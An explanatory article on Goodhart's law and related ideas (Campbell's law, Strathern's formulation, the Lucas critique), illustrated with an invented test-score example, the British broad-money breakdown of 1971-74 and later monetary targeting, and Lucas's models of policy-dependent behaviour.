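# Goodhart's law and related accounts of how proxy objectives fail

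## What a proxy is and what the four statements say

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 in a remark about money and inflation, and others have since applied it to exams, hospitals, academic publishing and the training of artificial intelligence. Writers usually group it with the Lucas critique, Campbell's law and a sentence by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

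School tests are an everyday example of what these statements describe. A school wants its pupils to know the syllabus but can't check everything they know, so it sets a test of a few dozen questions and treats the score as a guide to the rest. Donald Campbell, the American psychologist behind Campbell's law, wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under "normal teaching aimed at general competence". But once test scores become the goal of teaching, he wrote, they lose that value and distort the teaching too.

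The **goal**, written G, is what the school wants. The **proxy**, written M, is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the goal, in this case the test score. People who work with government statistics have long used the word this way. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* defines an indicator as a set of statistics that can serve as a proxy for things nobody can measure directly.

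The **discrepancy** is the difference between the two, M − G. Subtracting makes sense only if both are on one scale, so let G be the percentage of the syllabus a pupil has mastered and M the percentage of test questions the pupil gets right. Here is an invented class of six:

| Pupil | Goal G | Proxy M | Discrepancy M − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Ben | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Carla | 60 | 50 | −10 |
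| Dev | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Ella | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| Finn | 80 | 90 | +10 |

In a real school nobody could fill in the column for G, which is why the school needs a test. The discrepancy in this class comes from luck, because the questions happened to suit Ben, Dev and Finn. The simplest model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) also treats the discrepancy as luck, with M equal to G plus a random error from a normal distribution (the bell curve). The discrepancy can also come from cramming, cheating, or parts of the syllabus that the test leaves out.

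Statisticians have two standard ways of describing how well M tracks G. **Correlation** is a single number between −1 and 1 for the whole group. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, 0 when they show no straight-line tendency, and negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. For this class it is about 0.85. **Conditional expectation** is the average of one quantity among the cases where the other takes a particular value. Mathematicians write the average of G among pupils who scored 70 as E[G | M = 70]. Dev and Ella scored 70 and have mastered 60 and 80 per cent of the syllabus, so this average is 70. Finn is the only pupil who scored 90, and E[G | M = 90] is 80, so anyone who read his score as the percentage he has mastered would overestimate it by ten points.

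A **target** is a value of a measure that an authority asks or pays someone to reach, such as a class average of 75. **Optimisation pressure** is how hard someone pushes the proxy up by selecting among options, rewarding people or training a system. A teacher whose whole salary depends on the class average is under more pressure than one who could win a box of chocolates. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the size of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so they consider the problem especially critical for AI.

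### Selecting, rewarding and intervening

People put measures to use in at least three ways, and the ways go wrong differently.

Selection picks the options that score best without changing them. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a decision-maker, the "regulator", who cannot observe G and so accepts only the cases where M is at least some threshold c. A university that sets its threshold at 70 takes Dev, Ella and Finn. Their average mastery is 73, against 60 for the whole class, so selecting by test score has worked. If the university raises the threshold to 90, which means more optimisation pressure, it takes only Finn, whose mastery is 80.

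Rewarding people for the score brings the measure into somebody's motives. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as a sum:

agent's goal after the reward = agent's goal before + regulator's measure

A teacher who starts to care about test scores still cares about her pupils and her free evenings. She chooses how to raise the scores, and some ways of doing so are **gaming**, which means raising a measure by means that do not serve the goal. The problem is that the same number is often used both to measure a system and to motivate behaviour. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that metrics are useful for both purposes, but that using them naively can distort the system and undermine the original goal.

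Intervention means changing the measured quantity itself, or something on the causal path between it and the goal. A crude example is a teacher who alters the marks in the register. Steele (1999) gives a subtler one in *What is Goodhart's Law?* Couples buy wedding rings before they marry, and many have children afterwards, so ring sales in one year ought to predict births a year or so later. Suppose a government that wants slower population growth therefore restricts the sale of rings. Couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying, so births continue much as before and ring sales no longer predict them. Steele adds that the original correlation was not spurious. It depended on customs that held while people collected the data, but the rings did not cause the births.

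An intervention can also break a relationship that the decision-maker understood correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. If the planner puts enough of them in one area, they slow the wind, and the model is no longer accurate.

In practice the uses overlap. A university that publishes its threshold is selecting applicants, but it is also rewarding those who meet it, so applicants will try to meet it. The uses are still worth distinguishing because they fail under different conditions. Selection can disappoint even when nobody reacts to it or changes what is measured. Reward involves a second party with its own aims. Intervention can fail without a second party, if the decision-maker's own action changes how the measure relates to the goal.

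### The four statements

Goodhart spoke in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney about Britain's attempts to control inflation through the quantity of money. He proposed that any statistical regularity people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. The sentence can now be found in the reprint of his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), in which he calls the British experience since 1971 troublesome and at times unhappy. In an encyclopedia entry that a blog on central banking reposted, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the line as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

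In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas published "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique", which attacked the practice of comparing economic policies by means of large econometric models, sets of equations fitted to past data. Lucas argued that these equations record how people decided under the old policy, and that people decide differently when their circumstances change. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". As Steele explains, if the policy in force shaped the relationships in the data, nobody can use those relationships to predict what a different policy would do.

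Campbell was writing about the evaluation of social programmes, such as special teaching for disadvantaged children. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that the indicator also becomes more likely to distort and corrupt the very activities it is there to monitor. He counted these as two laws, called them pessimistic, and claimed they held "at least" for the American scene. He presented a version of the paper at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. The wording quoted here is from the December 1976 text. A journal republished the paper as Campbell (1979), so some later writers give that date.

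Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, whose teaching, research and administration were coming under increasing national scrutiny. Its statement is the shortest of the four: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin, whose essay on accountability Strathern cites, had published a similar sentence the year before.

Most people who quote "Goodhart's law" today are quoting Strathern. A typical blog post, alexwlchan's *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, prints her sentence under Goodhart's name to contrast it with Campbell's. The glossary entry by FORRT, a project that promotes training in open research, names Strathern as the source of the sentence, but defines Goodhart's law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. Neither of them claimed this. Goodhart's version requires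 pressure for the sake of control, and Strathern's requires a target. Goodhart himself credits the popular wording to Strathern, and Goodhart (2006) uses the 1975 wording when examining the European Central Bank's strategy in light of the law.

Goodhart's sentence is broader than Strathern's because it covers any statistical regularity, including one between two quantities that nobody would call a measure and a goal. It also includes the hedge "tend to", which Strathern's version lacks.

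### Weaker correlation, a stalled goal, a falling goal

The word "collapse" in Goodhart's sentence refers to a relationship between numbers. People who invoke the law are usually worried instead that they will stop getting what they want, or get less of it than before. As the invented class shows, any one of these failures can happen without the others.

The university admits everyone who scored 70 or more, which means Dev, Ella and Finn. Among these three, the correlation between score and mastery is only 0.5, down from 0.85 in the full class, so by Goodhart's standard the regularity has weakened a good deal. But their average mastery is 73, compared with 60 for the full class, so the university should be pleased.

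Now suppose that the school pays the teacher according to the scores. She drills the class in the test's style of question, and every pupil scores ten points more without knowing any more than before, so the goal has not changed. The correlation is still 0.85, because adding the same amount to every score does not affect it. A researcher who checked only the correlation would report that the test was as good as before.

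In the last case, the teacher makes time for the drilling by dropping part of the syllabus that the test doesn't cover. Scores rise by ten points, mastery falls by ten, and the correlation is again 0.85.

| Situation | Average M | Average G | Average discrepancy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class, before anyone uses the scores | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0.85 |
| University selects scores of 70 and over | 77 | 73 | +3 | 0.50 |
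| Drilling that teaches nothing | 70 | 60 | +10 | 0.85 |
| Drilling in place of the syllabus | 70 | 50 | +20 | 0.85 |

Conditional expectation can reveal a change that correlation misses. Before the drilling, the two pupils who scored 70, Dev and Ella, had mastered an average of 70 per cent of the syllabus. Afterwards they both score 80, and their average mastery is 70 per cent in the harmless version and 60 per cent in the harmful one. A given score now indicates less knowledge, although the ranking of the pupils has not changed.

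In real cases, drilling rarely helps everyone equally, so the correlation will often drop as well. But a drop by itself is poor evidence of harm. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests will probably correlate less afterwards, because pupils now differ less in a skill that helped the same ones do well on both. They note that this does not imply a worse outcome than no training, though further training may bring less benefit or do damage.

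Their own paper shifts between these meanings within a few paragraphs. It opens with metrics used so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which covers both a goal that stops improving and one that gets worse. It then defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, which is about correlation.

A claim that a proxy makes things worse must also say what they are worse than. As pressure on the proxy rises, the goal may climb, reach a peak and then decline. Past the peak, easing off would help, but the result may still be better than if nobody had used the measure. In the cobra story, which Manheim and Garrabrant retell as a "supposed" event, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and there were eventually more cobras than before the offer. If this happened,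 the result was worse than if there had been no reward, even though the count of dead cobras would have looked excellent throughout.

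## Goodhart's remark on money and why the relationship broke down

Behind Goodhart's 1975 remark was a statistical relationship he had helped to estimate between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank of England, where he was an adviser, used it as one argument for lifting controls on commercial bank lending in 1971. Within about two years, the relationship had broken down for the Bank's preferred definition of money, though a similar one for a narrower definition held up fairly well.

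### What the Bank hoped to steer by

To an economist, money means cash and bank deposits, not wealth in general. People hold it because they have to pay for things, and they usually give up some interest by doing so. They will want more of it when their incomes or prices are higher, and less when other assets pay better. The **demand-for-money function** puts this into an equation:

log(money people want) = a + b × log(real income) + c × log(prices) − d × log(1 + interest rate)

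Because of the logarithms, the coefficients can be read roughly as percentage changes. If b is 1, people whose real income rises by 1 per cent want 1 per cent more money. The interest rate is what they could earn by putting the money elsewhere, such as in a three-month loan to a local authority. People take time to rearrange their finances, so economists usually assumed that each quarter they close a fixed share of the gap between the money they have and the money they want.

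British statisticians had several definitions of money. **M1**, or narrow money, was roughly cash and current accounts. **M3**, or broad money, added deposits that earn interest. (The M in these names stands for money, not for a proxy.)

In 1970 the Bank published a study of these relationships by Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett. For M3, Goodhart and Crockett, in *The importance of money*, obtained this equation, among others:

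log(M3) = −0.54 + 0.24 × log(income) − 0.58 × log(1 + interest rate) + 0.83 × log(M3 last quarter)

Income here is in current pounds, so it combines real income and prices. The 0.83 means people close only 17 per cent of the gap each quarter, and dividing the other coefficients by 0.17 gives their long-run effects. If incomes rise by 1 per cent, people eventually hold about 1.4 per cent more broad money. If the interest rate rises from 7 to 8 per cent, they hold about 0.5 per cent less in the same quarter and eventually about 3 per cent less.

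A central bank that trusted this equation could use it to judge whether spending was rising too fast and to decide how much to change interest rates. Suppose it wants incomes to rise by 5 per cent. At unchanged interest rates, people would eventually want about 7 per cent more M3, so if M3 is heading for growth of 10 per cent, spending is probably rising too fast. Raising the interest rate by about one point should remove the extra 3 per cent, without the central bank having to tell any commercial bank how much to lend. Broad money is the proxy here, and the goal is steady growth of spending and prices.

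All of this depends on the coefficients staying constant, and British economists disagreed about whether they would. The Radcliffe Committee argued in its 1959 report on the monetary system that money had many close substitutes and that controlling its quantity was not critical. The monetarists, led by the American economist Milton Friedman, thought the demand for money was predictable and its quantity very important. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank therefore assigned him to find out how predictable the demand was in Britain.

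Goodhart and Crockett judged the demand for money more predictable than the Radcliffe Committee would have imagined, but probably not predictable enough for short-term policy. The M3 equation fitted the past closely, with a typical error of about 0.9 per cent, but it used only 26 quarters of data. Money and incomes also both rose over those years, and two series that rise together nearly always appear related. When Goodhart and Crockett looked at changes from quarter to quarter instead of levels, none of their equations accounted for more than 22 per cent of the variation.

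They also said why it might stop being predictable. The past stability of the ratio between incomes and money was "no guarantee of its stability in the future" if the authorities changed the rules of the game. And a relationship estimated when nobody was trying hard to control the money supply might be a poor guide once somebody was. This is very nearly Goodhart's law, five years early and without the joke. (Lucas made a general argument of this kind in 1976.)

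### The case for Competition and Credit Control

The main British banks had been under direct credit controls more or less continuously since 1939. By the late 1960s these controls were ceilings on how much each bank could lend. The large high-street banks, known as the clearing banks, also ran a cartel that fixed interest rates. They paid 2 percentage points below Bank rate, the Bank of England's official rate, on deposit accounts, and did not compete for depositors by offering more.

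Many people at the Bank disliked the ceilings. The ceilings froze the structure of the banking industry and pushed borrowers towards lenders outside the controls, a process called **disintermediation**. They were also hard to enforce. British firms borrowed mainly by overdraft, and customers decided when to draw on the facilities they had been granted, so a bank could exceed its ceiling without agreeing to any new facilities. On Christmas Eve 1970 John Fforde, the director in charge of the Bank's domestic operations, wrote an impassioned paper urging his colleagues to press for the end of the system.

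The 1970 equations supported the case for removing the ceilings. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control money through interest rates instead. The Treasury worried that credit would explode. According to Goodhart's *Competition and Credit Control* (2014), the Bank replied by citing another result from his work with Crockett, that imposing ceilings had no statistically significant effect on M3. The Bank argued that there was therefore no reason to expect removing them to have an effect either.

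This argument was flawed because the Bank was proposing to abolish the cartel along with the ceilings, and the data contained no period in which the clearing banks had competed freely for deposits. Throughout the years that Goodhart and Crockett studied, the cartel had kept a constant gap between the rate banks charged borrowers and the rate they paid depositors, so no statistical method could show from that sample what would happen if the gap changed.

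Goodhart saw part of the danger in notes of February 1971, which he quotes from the Bank's files. He warned that M3 would mislead the authorities after the reform, because people would shift funds into bank deposits in large and unpredictable amounts that meant little for the economy. He recommended watching M1 instead. He also thought the Bank should consider keeping a power to cap the interest that banks could offer, in case competition became disorderly, and he doubted that the Bank could control money in any single quarter without "really violent interest rate variations". The paper that went to the Treasury weakened the advice about M1 and left out the cap. Goodhart maintains that everything in it was accurate and believed to be true, but says that the Bank drafted it to calm the Treasury's fears and withheld the worries of a few of its own staff.

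Goodhart has a personal stake in this account, which he gave more than forty years after the events. But the warnings in the 1970 study were published before the reform. The Bank published its plan, *Competition and Credit Control*, in May 1971. The new arrangements began in September, abolishing the ceilings and the cartel and applying a single reserve asset requirement of 12.5 per cent to all banks.

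### How broad money came loose

The clearing banks now began to compete for large deposits. They offered better rates on sums above £10,000 or £25,000 and bid in the money markets, where companies and institutions lend large amounts for short periods. They also issued **certificates of deposit** in their own names for the first time. A certificate of deposit is a receipt for money left with a bank for a fixed period, which the holder can sell before then. Other banks had issued them since 1968. The value of sterling certificates held outside the banks grew from about £420 million in September 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972.

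Company treasurers could now earn a competitive rate on spare cash in a bank, where it counted as part of M3, rather than lending it to a local authority as they might have before. When interest rates rose generally, they had less reason to move the cash out, because banks raised their rates on large deposits too. The old equation included the rates available elsewhere but not the rate paid on money itself.

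Competition also narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates, which increased both the banks' loans and their deposits. Most large firms had money on deposit and an overdraft they hadn't fully used. A firm with a bill to pay can run down the deposit or draw on the overdraft. When borrowing costs much more than deposits earn, it uses the deposit, and M3 falls if the money leaves the banking system, for instance to pay taxes. When the gap is small, it may as well borrow and leave the deposit alone.

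At times in 1972 and 1973, the gap between lending and deposit rates turned negative. Banks charged their best customers 1 percentage point above a base rate that they adjusted slowly, while deposit rates in the money market changed daily. In a hypothetical case with a base rate of 9 per cent, a first-class company could borrow £1 million at 10 per cent, put it in a certificate of deposit paying 10.5 per cent, and make £5,000 a year. M3 would rise by £1 million, although nobody had bought or produced anything. Bankers called this round-tripping or the merry-go-round.

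One of the Bank's own controls made it worse. The Bank could require commercial banks to place "special deposits" with it, which was meant to reduce the funds they had for lending. But Goodhart writes that this narrowed the gap between lending and deposit rates still further and encouraged more of the merry-go-round.

The authorities raised interest rates to 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. Growth of M1 slowed that year as rates rose, much as the 1970 work would suggest, but M3 kept growing fast, at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent in the first six banking months of the 1973–74 financial year.

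### The size of the forecast errors

In 1974 the Bank published *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a study of the breakdown written largely by Graham Hacche of its Economic Section. Hacche fitted new equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, the last quarter before the reform could have had much effect, and used them to forecast each of the next ten quarters. The test was fairly lenient because each forecast used the actual figures for incomes, prices and interest rates, and the actual amount of money in the previous quarter, so an error in one quarter did not carry over to the next.

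| | M1 (narrow) | M3 (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, third quarter of 1971 to first quarter of 1974 | about 20% | about 75% |
| Standard error of the equation | 1.35% | 0.95% |
| Quarters, out of ten, in which money exceeded the forecast | 7 | 9 |
| Quarters in which it did so by more than two standard errors | 2 | 8 |

The standard error is the size of miss that was typical while the equation was being fitted. If nothing has changed, a miss of more than twice that size should come up about once in twenty quarters. For M3 it came up in eight out of ten, always in the same direction. (The historian Duncan Needham puts the growth of broad money in this episode at 72 per cent, close to Hacche's figure.)

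Companies accounted for much of the surge. Their holdings of M3 roughly doubled, and in the third quarter of 1973 they exceeded the forecast by more than 11 per cent, over five times the standard error. Households' holdings were in line with the forecast until early 1973, with only one significant miss in six quarters. After that, households also held more than the equation predicted, and by early 1974 the forecast error was almost four times the standard error.

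This pattern fits the explanation based on competition for deposits quite well. The equation for M1, which contained no interest-bearing deposits, did best. The worst was the one for companies, which were the customers most likely to use certificates of deposit and the money markets. Households' late departure from their equation is harder to explain, though Hacche notes that they generally seemed slow to adjust.

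He also tried to repair the M3 equation. He extended the data to the end of 1972 and added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, set to zero for the period before the reform. The estimates showed that people held more broad money when it paid more interest, as expected, and the effect was statistically significant. Over the next five quarters, the repaired equation predicted too much in some quarters and too little in others, but only one of its errors was significant.

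This suggests that people were still responding predictably, but to something the old equation omitted. The repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because only five quarters of the new data came from after the reform and Hacche tried four versions of the variable before choosing one. Other coefficients also shifted, and a similar equation for companies overpredicted in four quarters out of five. Hacche himself warned against confidence in any stable demand for money while the rules for banks were changing.

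### A change of regime or lax policy?

Goodhart argued that the change of regime altered what a bank deposit was worth to its owner. His critics said that policy was too loose, so the banks created more money than people wanted to hold, and for a while people held the excess. On this view the equation still described how much money people wanted, but it failed in 1972 and 1973 because they had more than that.

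The critics had some strong evidence. Edward Heath's government was pursuing a "dash for growth", and house and property prices soared. M3 growth rose and then fell, and inflation later did the same, peaking at over 25 per cent. Most British monetarists became more convinced than ever that broad money was the quantity to watch. Goodhart accepts that policy was "far too weak" in hindsight. In the 2014 account he adds that ministers were unwilling to raise interest rates while they were asking businesses to hold down prices. He doesn't try to settle how much of the inflation came from money and how much from higher oil prices and the indexing of wages to prices.

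But loose policy by itself doesn't explain the forecast errors. Hacche's equations already included the incomes, prices and interest rates of the time, so if cheap credit had raised spending, and spending had raised the demand for money, the forecasts would have risen too. The critics must therefore also claim that people were holding money they did not want. Hacche attributed this version to the economists M. J. Artis and M. K. Lewis, among others, and raised several difficulties for it. There was no sign of excess money in M1, or in households' holdings during 1972. Companies kept borrowing from the banks, which is hard to explain if they already had more money than they wanted. It was also unclear how the Bank could have oversupplied money when it did not set the quantity directly, but tried to influence it through interest rates.

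The last objection is less decisive than he suggests. A central bank that holds interest rates too low can let banks lend a great deal, and when the borrowers spend the money, the deposits end up with people who never asked for them. The questions about M1 and companies are harder for the critics to answer. Hacche also cited Canada, which had abolished its own banking cartel and freed interest rates in 1967. Over the next two years, its money figures departed from past experience in a similar way.

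A change of regime explains the gap between the M3 forecasts and what happened better than lax policy does, although lax policy does more to explain the boom. Round-tripping was only part of the regime effect. An official review of the six months in 1973 found that M3 had risen by £1,000 million more than forecast. Lending had exceeded its forecast by nearly as much, and round-tripping explained perhaps a third of that excess. The underlying growth of credit had also been much stronger than expected.

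### The footnote and what it was about

When Goodhart went to Sydney in 1975, he was thinking about other countries as well as Britain. He writes that demand-for-money equations broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the equation for the central bank's preferred definition of money almost always broke down the most. He turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote".

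Goodhart's 1997 wording differs from the one in the 1984 reprint. In the earlier sentence, a regularity will "tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it. In the 1997 version, a regularity that people have observed in the past "will collapse" whenever a government "seeks to rely on" it for control. The new wording drops "tend to", replaces the unnamed source of pressure with a government, and makes relying on the regularity enough to cause the collapse. He presents this as the law itself, without saying that he has reworded it, and finds it "slightly odd" that his public reputation should rest on a minor footnote.

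The 1997 version describes the British events better. The Bank relied on a regularity when it argued that it could do without the ceilings. "Pressure" suggests that somebody was forcing the number up or down, which does not describe well what the authorities were doing to M3 before late 1973.

The British case is further still from the popular reading, in which a measure becomes unreliable because somebody makes it a target. Britain had no published money target between 1971 and 1975. In those years the Bank watched the money figures and treated M3 as its main measure of monetary conditions, partly because it could trace changes in M3 to bank lending and government borrowing. The German central bank published a monetary target in 1974 and the American central bank in 1975, but the British government followed only under the pressure of the 1976 sterling crisis. Nobody rewarded the clearing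 banks for a particular value of M3, either. They bid for deposits to gain market share, and companies borrowed and redeposited the money for profit. It would be wrong to call this gaming, since none of them was trying to make a measure look good.

So the episode is closer to an intervention that changed how the measure related to the goal. That relationship had depended on the rules under which banks and their customers made decisions, and the Bank changed those rules.

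The observation about preferred definitions is the only part of Goodhart's account that suggests official attention itself did some harm, but the evidence for it is thin. *Whither Now?* gives no count of countries and names only one foreign study, of the United States. At least for Britain, there is also a more ordinary explanation. The Bank preferred a broad measure, and broad measures include the interest-bearing deposits that a banking reform was most likely to disturb. Goodhart's warning of February 1971 relied on this reasoning, which would have applied whichever measure the Bank preferred.

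### The corset and the published targets

The authorities eventually put pressure on the banks' deposits. In November 1973 Heath demanded slower money growth without higher interest rates, and Fforde asked Goodhart for options. Within days Goodhart proposed a penalty on banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. The banks had caused the trouble by bidding for deposits, so "the punishment fitted the crime". A colleague named the scheme the **corset** because it was an external constraint that hid internal flab.

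The corset seemed to work at first. M3 growth fell sharply in early 1974, though companies were probably also unwinding some of their round trips then. The government brought the corset back after the 1976 crisis, around the time it began to publish money targets, and by then the banks were better prepared. They arranged for customers to borrow through bills, tradable promises to pay that other investors could hold, so credit grew without adding to the deposits that the Bank penalised. This episode fits the popular reading much better, because the banks had a motive to keep a particular number down and did so while much of the lending continued elsewhere.

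Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the election of 1979 and gave broad money a larger role in policy than ever. They chose to measure it by £M3, the sterling part of M3. Goodhart and others at the Bank warned that its link with incomes was too unreliable for this role, but the government wanted its policy to look firm and published the targets without caveats. The Treasury's medium-term financial strategy of March 1980 set a target range of 7 to 11 per cent for £M3 growth in 1980–81, falling by a percentage point a year to 4 to 8 per cent in 1983–84. £M3 grew by about 19 per cent in 1980–81 and about 13 per cent in 1981–82, when the target range was 6 to 10 per cent.

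Part of the overshoot came from lending that had been hidden from the measure. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, banks and their customers could avoid the corset by doing business abroad, so there was little point in keeping it. When the corset was removed in the summer of 1980, the Bank expected the returning business to add a little over 2 per cent to £M3 in June, but £M3 rose by nearly 5 per cent in one month. The rise made the new strategy look ridiculous, and Goodhart recalls that Thatcher came back from her summer holiday unsure whether the Bank were "fools or knaves".

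For several years he and his colleagues waited for the extra money to feed through into spending, as many people believed it had after 1973, but it never did. Inflation came down at almost exactly the rate the government had wanted, under high interest rates, a very strong pound and a tougher line with the trade unions. Output also fell sharply, and manufacturers struggled to compete abroad. Judged by £M3, policy was too loose, but judged by the narrower measures it was, if anything, too tight. Raising interest rates until £M3 was back within its range would have made the recession deeper.

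This second failure weakens the monetarist reading of the first. If a surge in broad money were enough to cause inflation, inflation should have surged again in the early 1980s. The second failure is still not a clear example of a target destroying a measure, because the corset gave the banks a reason to change what they did, while publishing a range for £M3 did not. Removing the corset along with exchange controls was another large change of regime, much like the one in 1971.

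The government responded by setting targets for several measures of money, some narrow and some broad, but gradually lost confidence in all of them. The American central bank was having similar trouble with M1, the kind of measure that had remained predictable in Britain in 1973. By 1983 Nigel Lawson, the new Chancellor, was looking for another guide for policy, and he later tried to tie the pound to the German mark.

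## The Lucas critique and models in which behaviour depends on the rule

Goodhart's case was a single equation that failed after one change of regime. The Lucas critique extends the point to almost any equation that summarises people's decisions. Such an equation can fail even when nobody games a measure, because households and firms look ahead and a new policy changes what they expect.

### An equation with the policy rule inside it

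Stripped down, each of the large models that economists used to compare policies is one equation, which Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, wrote roughly like this:

next period's y = F(y, x, θ, ε)

Here y is the state of the economy, including output, prices and unemployment, x is what the government sets, such as tax rates, and ε is a random shock. The coefficients θ (theta) describe how strongly households and firms respond, and F is the form of the equation. An economist would estimate θ from past data, put in a different series of values for x, and predict y.

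This works only if θ stays the same when the government behaves differently. Lucas saw no reason to expect that, since people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do. He therefore added an equation for the government:

x = G(y, λ, η)

The letter λ (lambda) stands for the policy rule, for instance how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by a point, and η is a random departure from the rule. The first equation then becomes

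next period's y = F(y, x, θ(λ), ε)

where θ(λ) means that the coefficients depend on the rule. A change of rule now has two effects. It changes the values of x, and it changes how people respond to any given x. The standard simulations included only the first.

Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead. But he noticed that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and shifted the intercept to compensate when recent errors all ran in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts, but they don't help anyone choose a policy, because updating θ after it has moved doesn't show where it will go under an untried rule.

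### Inflation and unemployment

Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows this equation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation has averaged 2 per cent for years, so people expect 2 per cent. An economist who has no data on expectations will find that the figures lie exactly on the line

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

According to this line, a government that accepts inflation of 6 per cent can have unemployment of 3 per cent. The government tries this, and in the first year unemployment falls to 3 per cent. Then people come to expect inflation of 6 per cent. The term in brackets is now zero, so unemployment returns to 5 per cent, with inflation four points higher than before.

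In this example, λ is the average inflation rate the government produces, and the intercept is the coefficient that changes. Once expectations have adjusted, the intercept is θ(λ) = 5 + 0.5λ, which equals 6 under the old policy and 8 under the new one.

The relationship still holds under each policy. If inflation varies by a point either way under each, the old years have inflation of 1, 2 and 3 per cent and the new years 5, 6 and 7, with unemployment of 5.5, 5 and 4.5 per cent both times. The correlation between inflation and unemployment is −1 within each set of years but only −0.38 across all six. A line fitted to the old years would still forecast well if the old policy returned, and a line fitted to the new years forecasts well under the new policy, but neither shows the effect of changing the policy.

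Lucas assumed **rational expectations**, meaning that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. The prediction in the example fails even under a much weaker assumption. If expected inflation rises only halfway, to 4 per cent, unemployment will be 4 per cent rather than the predicted 3.

His own model of inflation also explains why the slope can change. A seller sees the price of her own goods but not, at first, the general price level. When her price rises unexpectedly, she has to guess how much of the rise is a real improvement in what her goods will buy. Her best guess is the share

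τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general level itself. If the two are equal, she treats half of the unexpected rise as real and increases her output accordingly. If the government makes inflation more erratic and σ² quadruples, the share drops to a fifth, so the same surprise now produces only 40 per cent of the earlier response. A government that keeps using surprise inflation to raise output therefore weakens the response it is relying on.

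### A tax credit that does more than the equation predicts

Lucas also gave an example in which the usual method underestimates a policy's effect. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much investment tax credits increase firms' purchases of equipment, treating every change in the credit as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is supposed to be temporary, so that firms hurry to buy before it ends.

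The size of the error follows from what it costs a firm to use a machine for one year. In this example, a machine is priced at $100, with interest at 14 per cent and depreciation at 15 per cent a year, the rates Lucas used. The credit of 10 per cent is invented, and the example leaves out taxes on profits. The cost of a year's use is what the firm pays for the machine, plus a year's interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year.

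| Situation | Price paid plus interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| No credit now, one chance in five of one next year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| Credit now, certain to end next year | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit saves the firm only $2.90 a year because it also lowers the machine's second-hand value. With an occasional credit, the cost falls from $30.70 to $17.60 when the credit takes effect, a saving of $13.10. That is about 4.5 times as much, the ratio Lucas reported for a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller after accounting for firms' delays in buying equipment, but still thought the true effect might be several times the estimate.

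### Modelling what policy leaves alone

Lucas proposed that economists estimate the function θ(λ) instead of a single θ. To do that, they need to know the things underlying the fitted equation that the policy doesn't alter. In the tax example, these are the output a machine produces, how fast it wears out and how much customers want the product. An economist can then work out what a sensible firm would do under each rule. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) describes how economists responded by moving towards models with explicit expectations and "deep" parameters of taste and technology, and by starting to compare rules for setting interest rates instead of particular paths for them.

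The remedy applies only to rules that people know. If a government acts without any pattern that firms can recognise, an economist can't work out what they expect, and Lucas thought that no future model would solve this problem. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". He argued that economists can evaluate only rules, but he did not claim to have shown that fixed rules work better than case-by-case judgement.

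A harder problem is knowing which parameters are deep, because including expectations in a model doesn't by itself make its parameters independent of policy. Lucas's model of sellers implies that the 0.5 in the unemployment example also depends on policy, because policy affects how volatile prices are. A model that treats the 0.5 as a fixed fact about workers and firms, and lets only expectations change, would miss this effect. The Federal Reserve economists Estrella and Fuhrer found evidence that some forward-looking models were less stable across changes of monetary policy than backward-looking models that also fitted the data better.

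### Does the effect show up in data?

The logic persuaded most economists, but evidence for it was scarce. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and reported that "virtually no evidence exists" to substantiate the critique. They also tested an equation for British money demand, the same kind of relationship that had prompted Goodhart's remark, for **super exogeneity**, meaning that its coefficients stay the same when the process behind its explanatory variables changes. They counted the result as a refutation of the critique.

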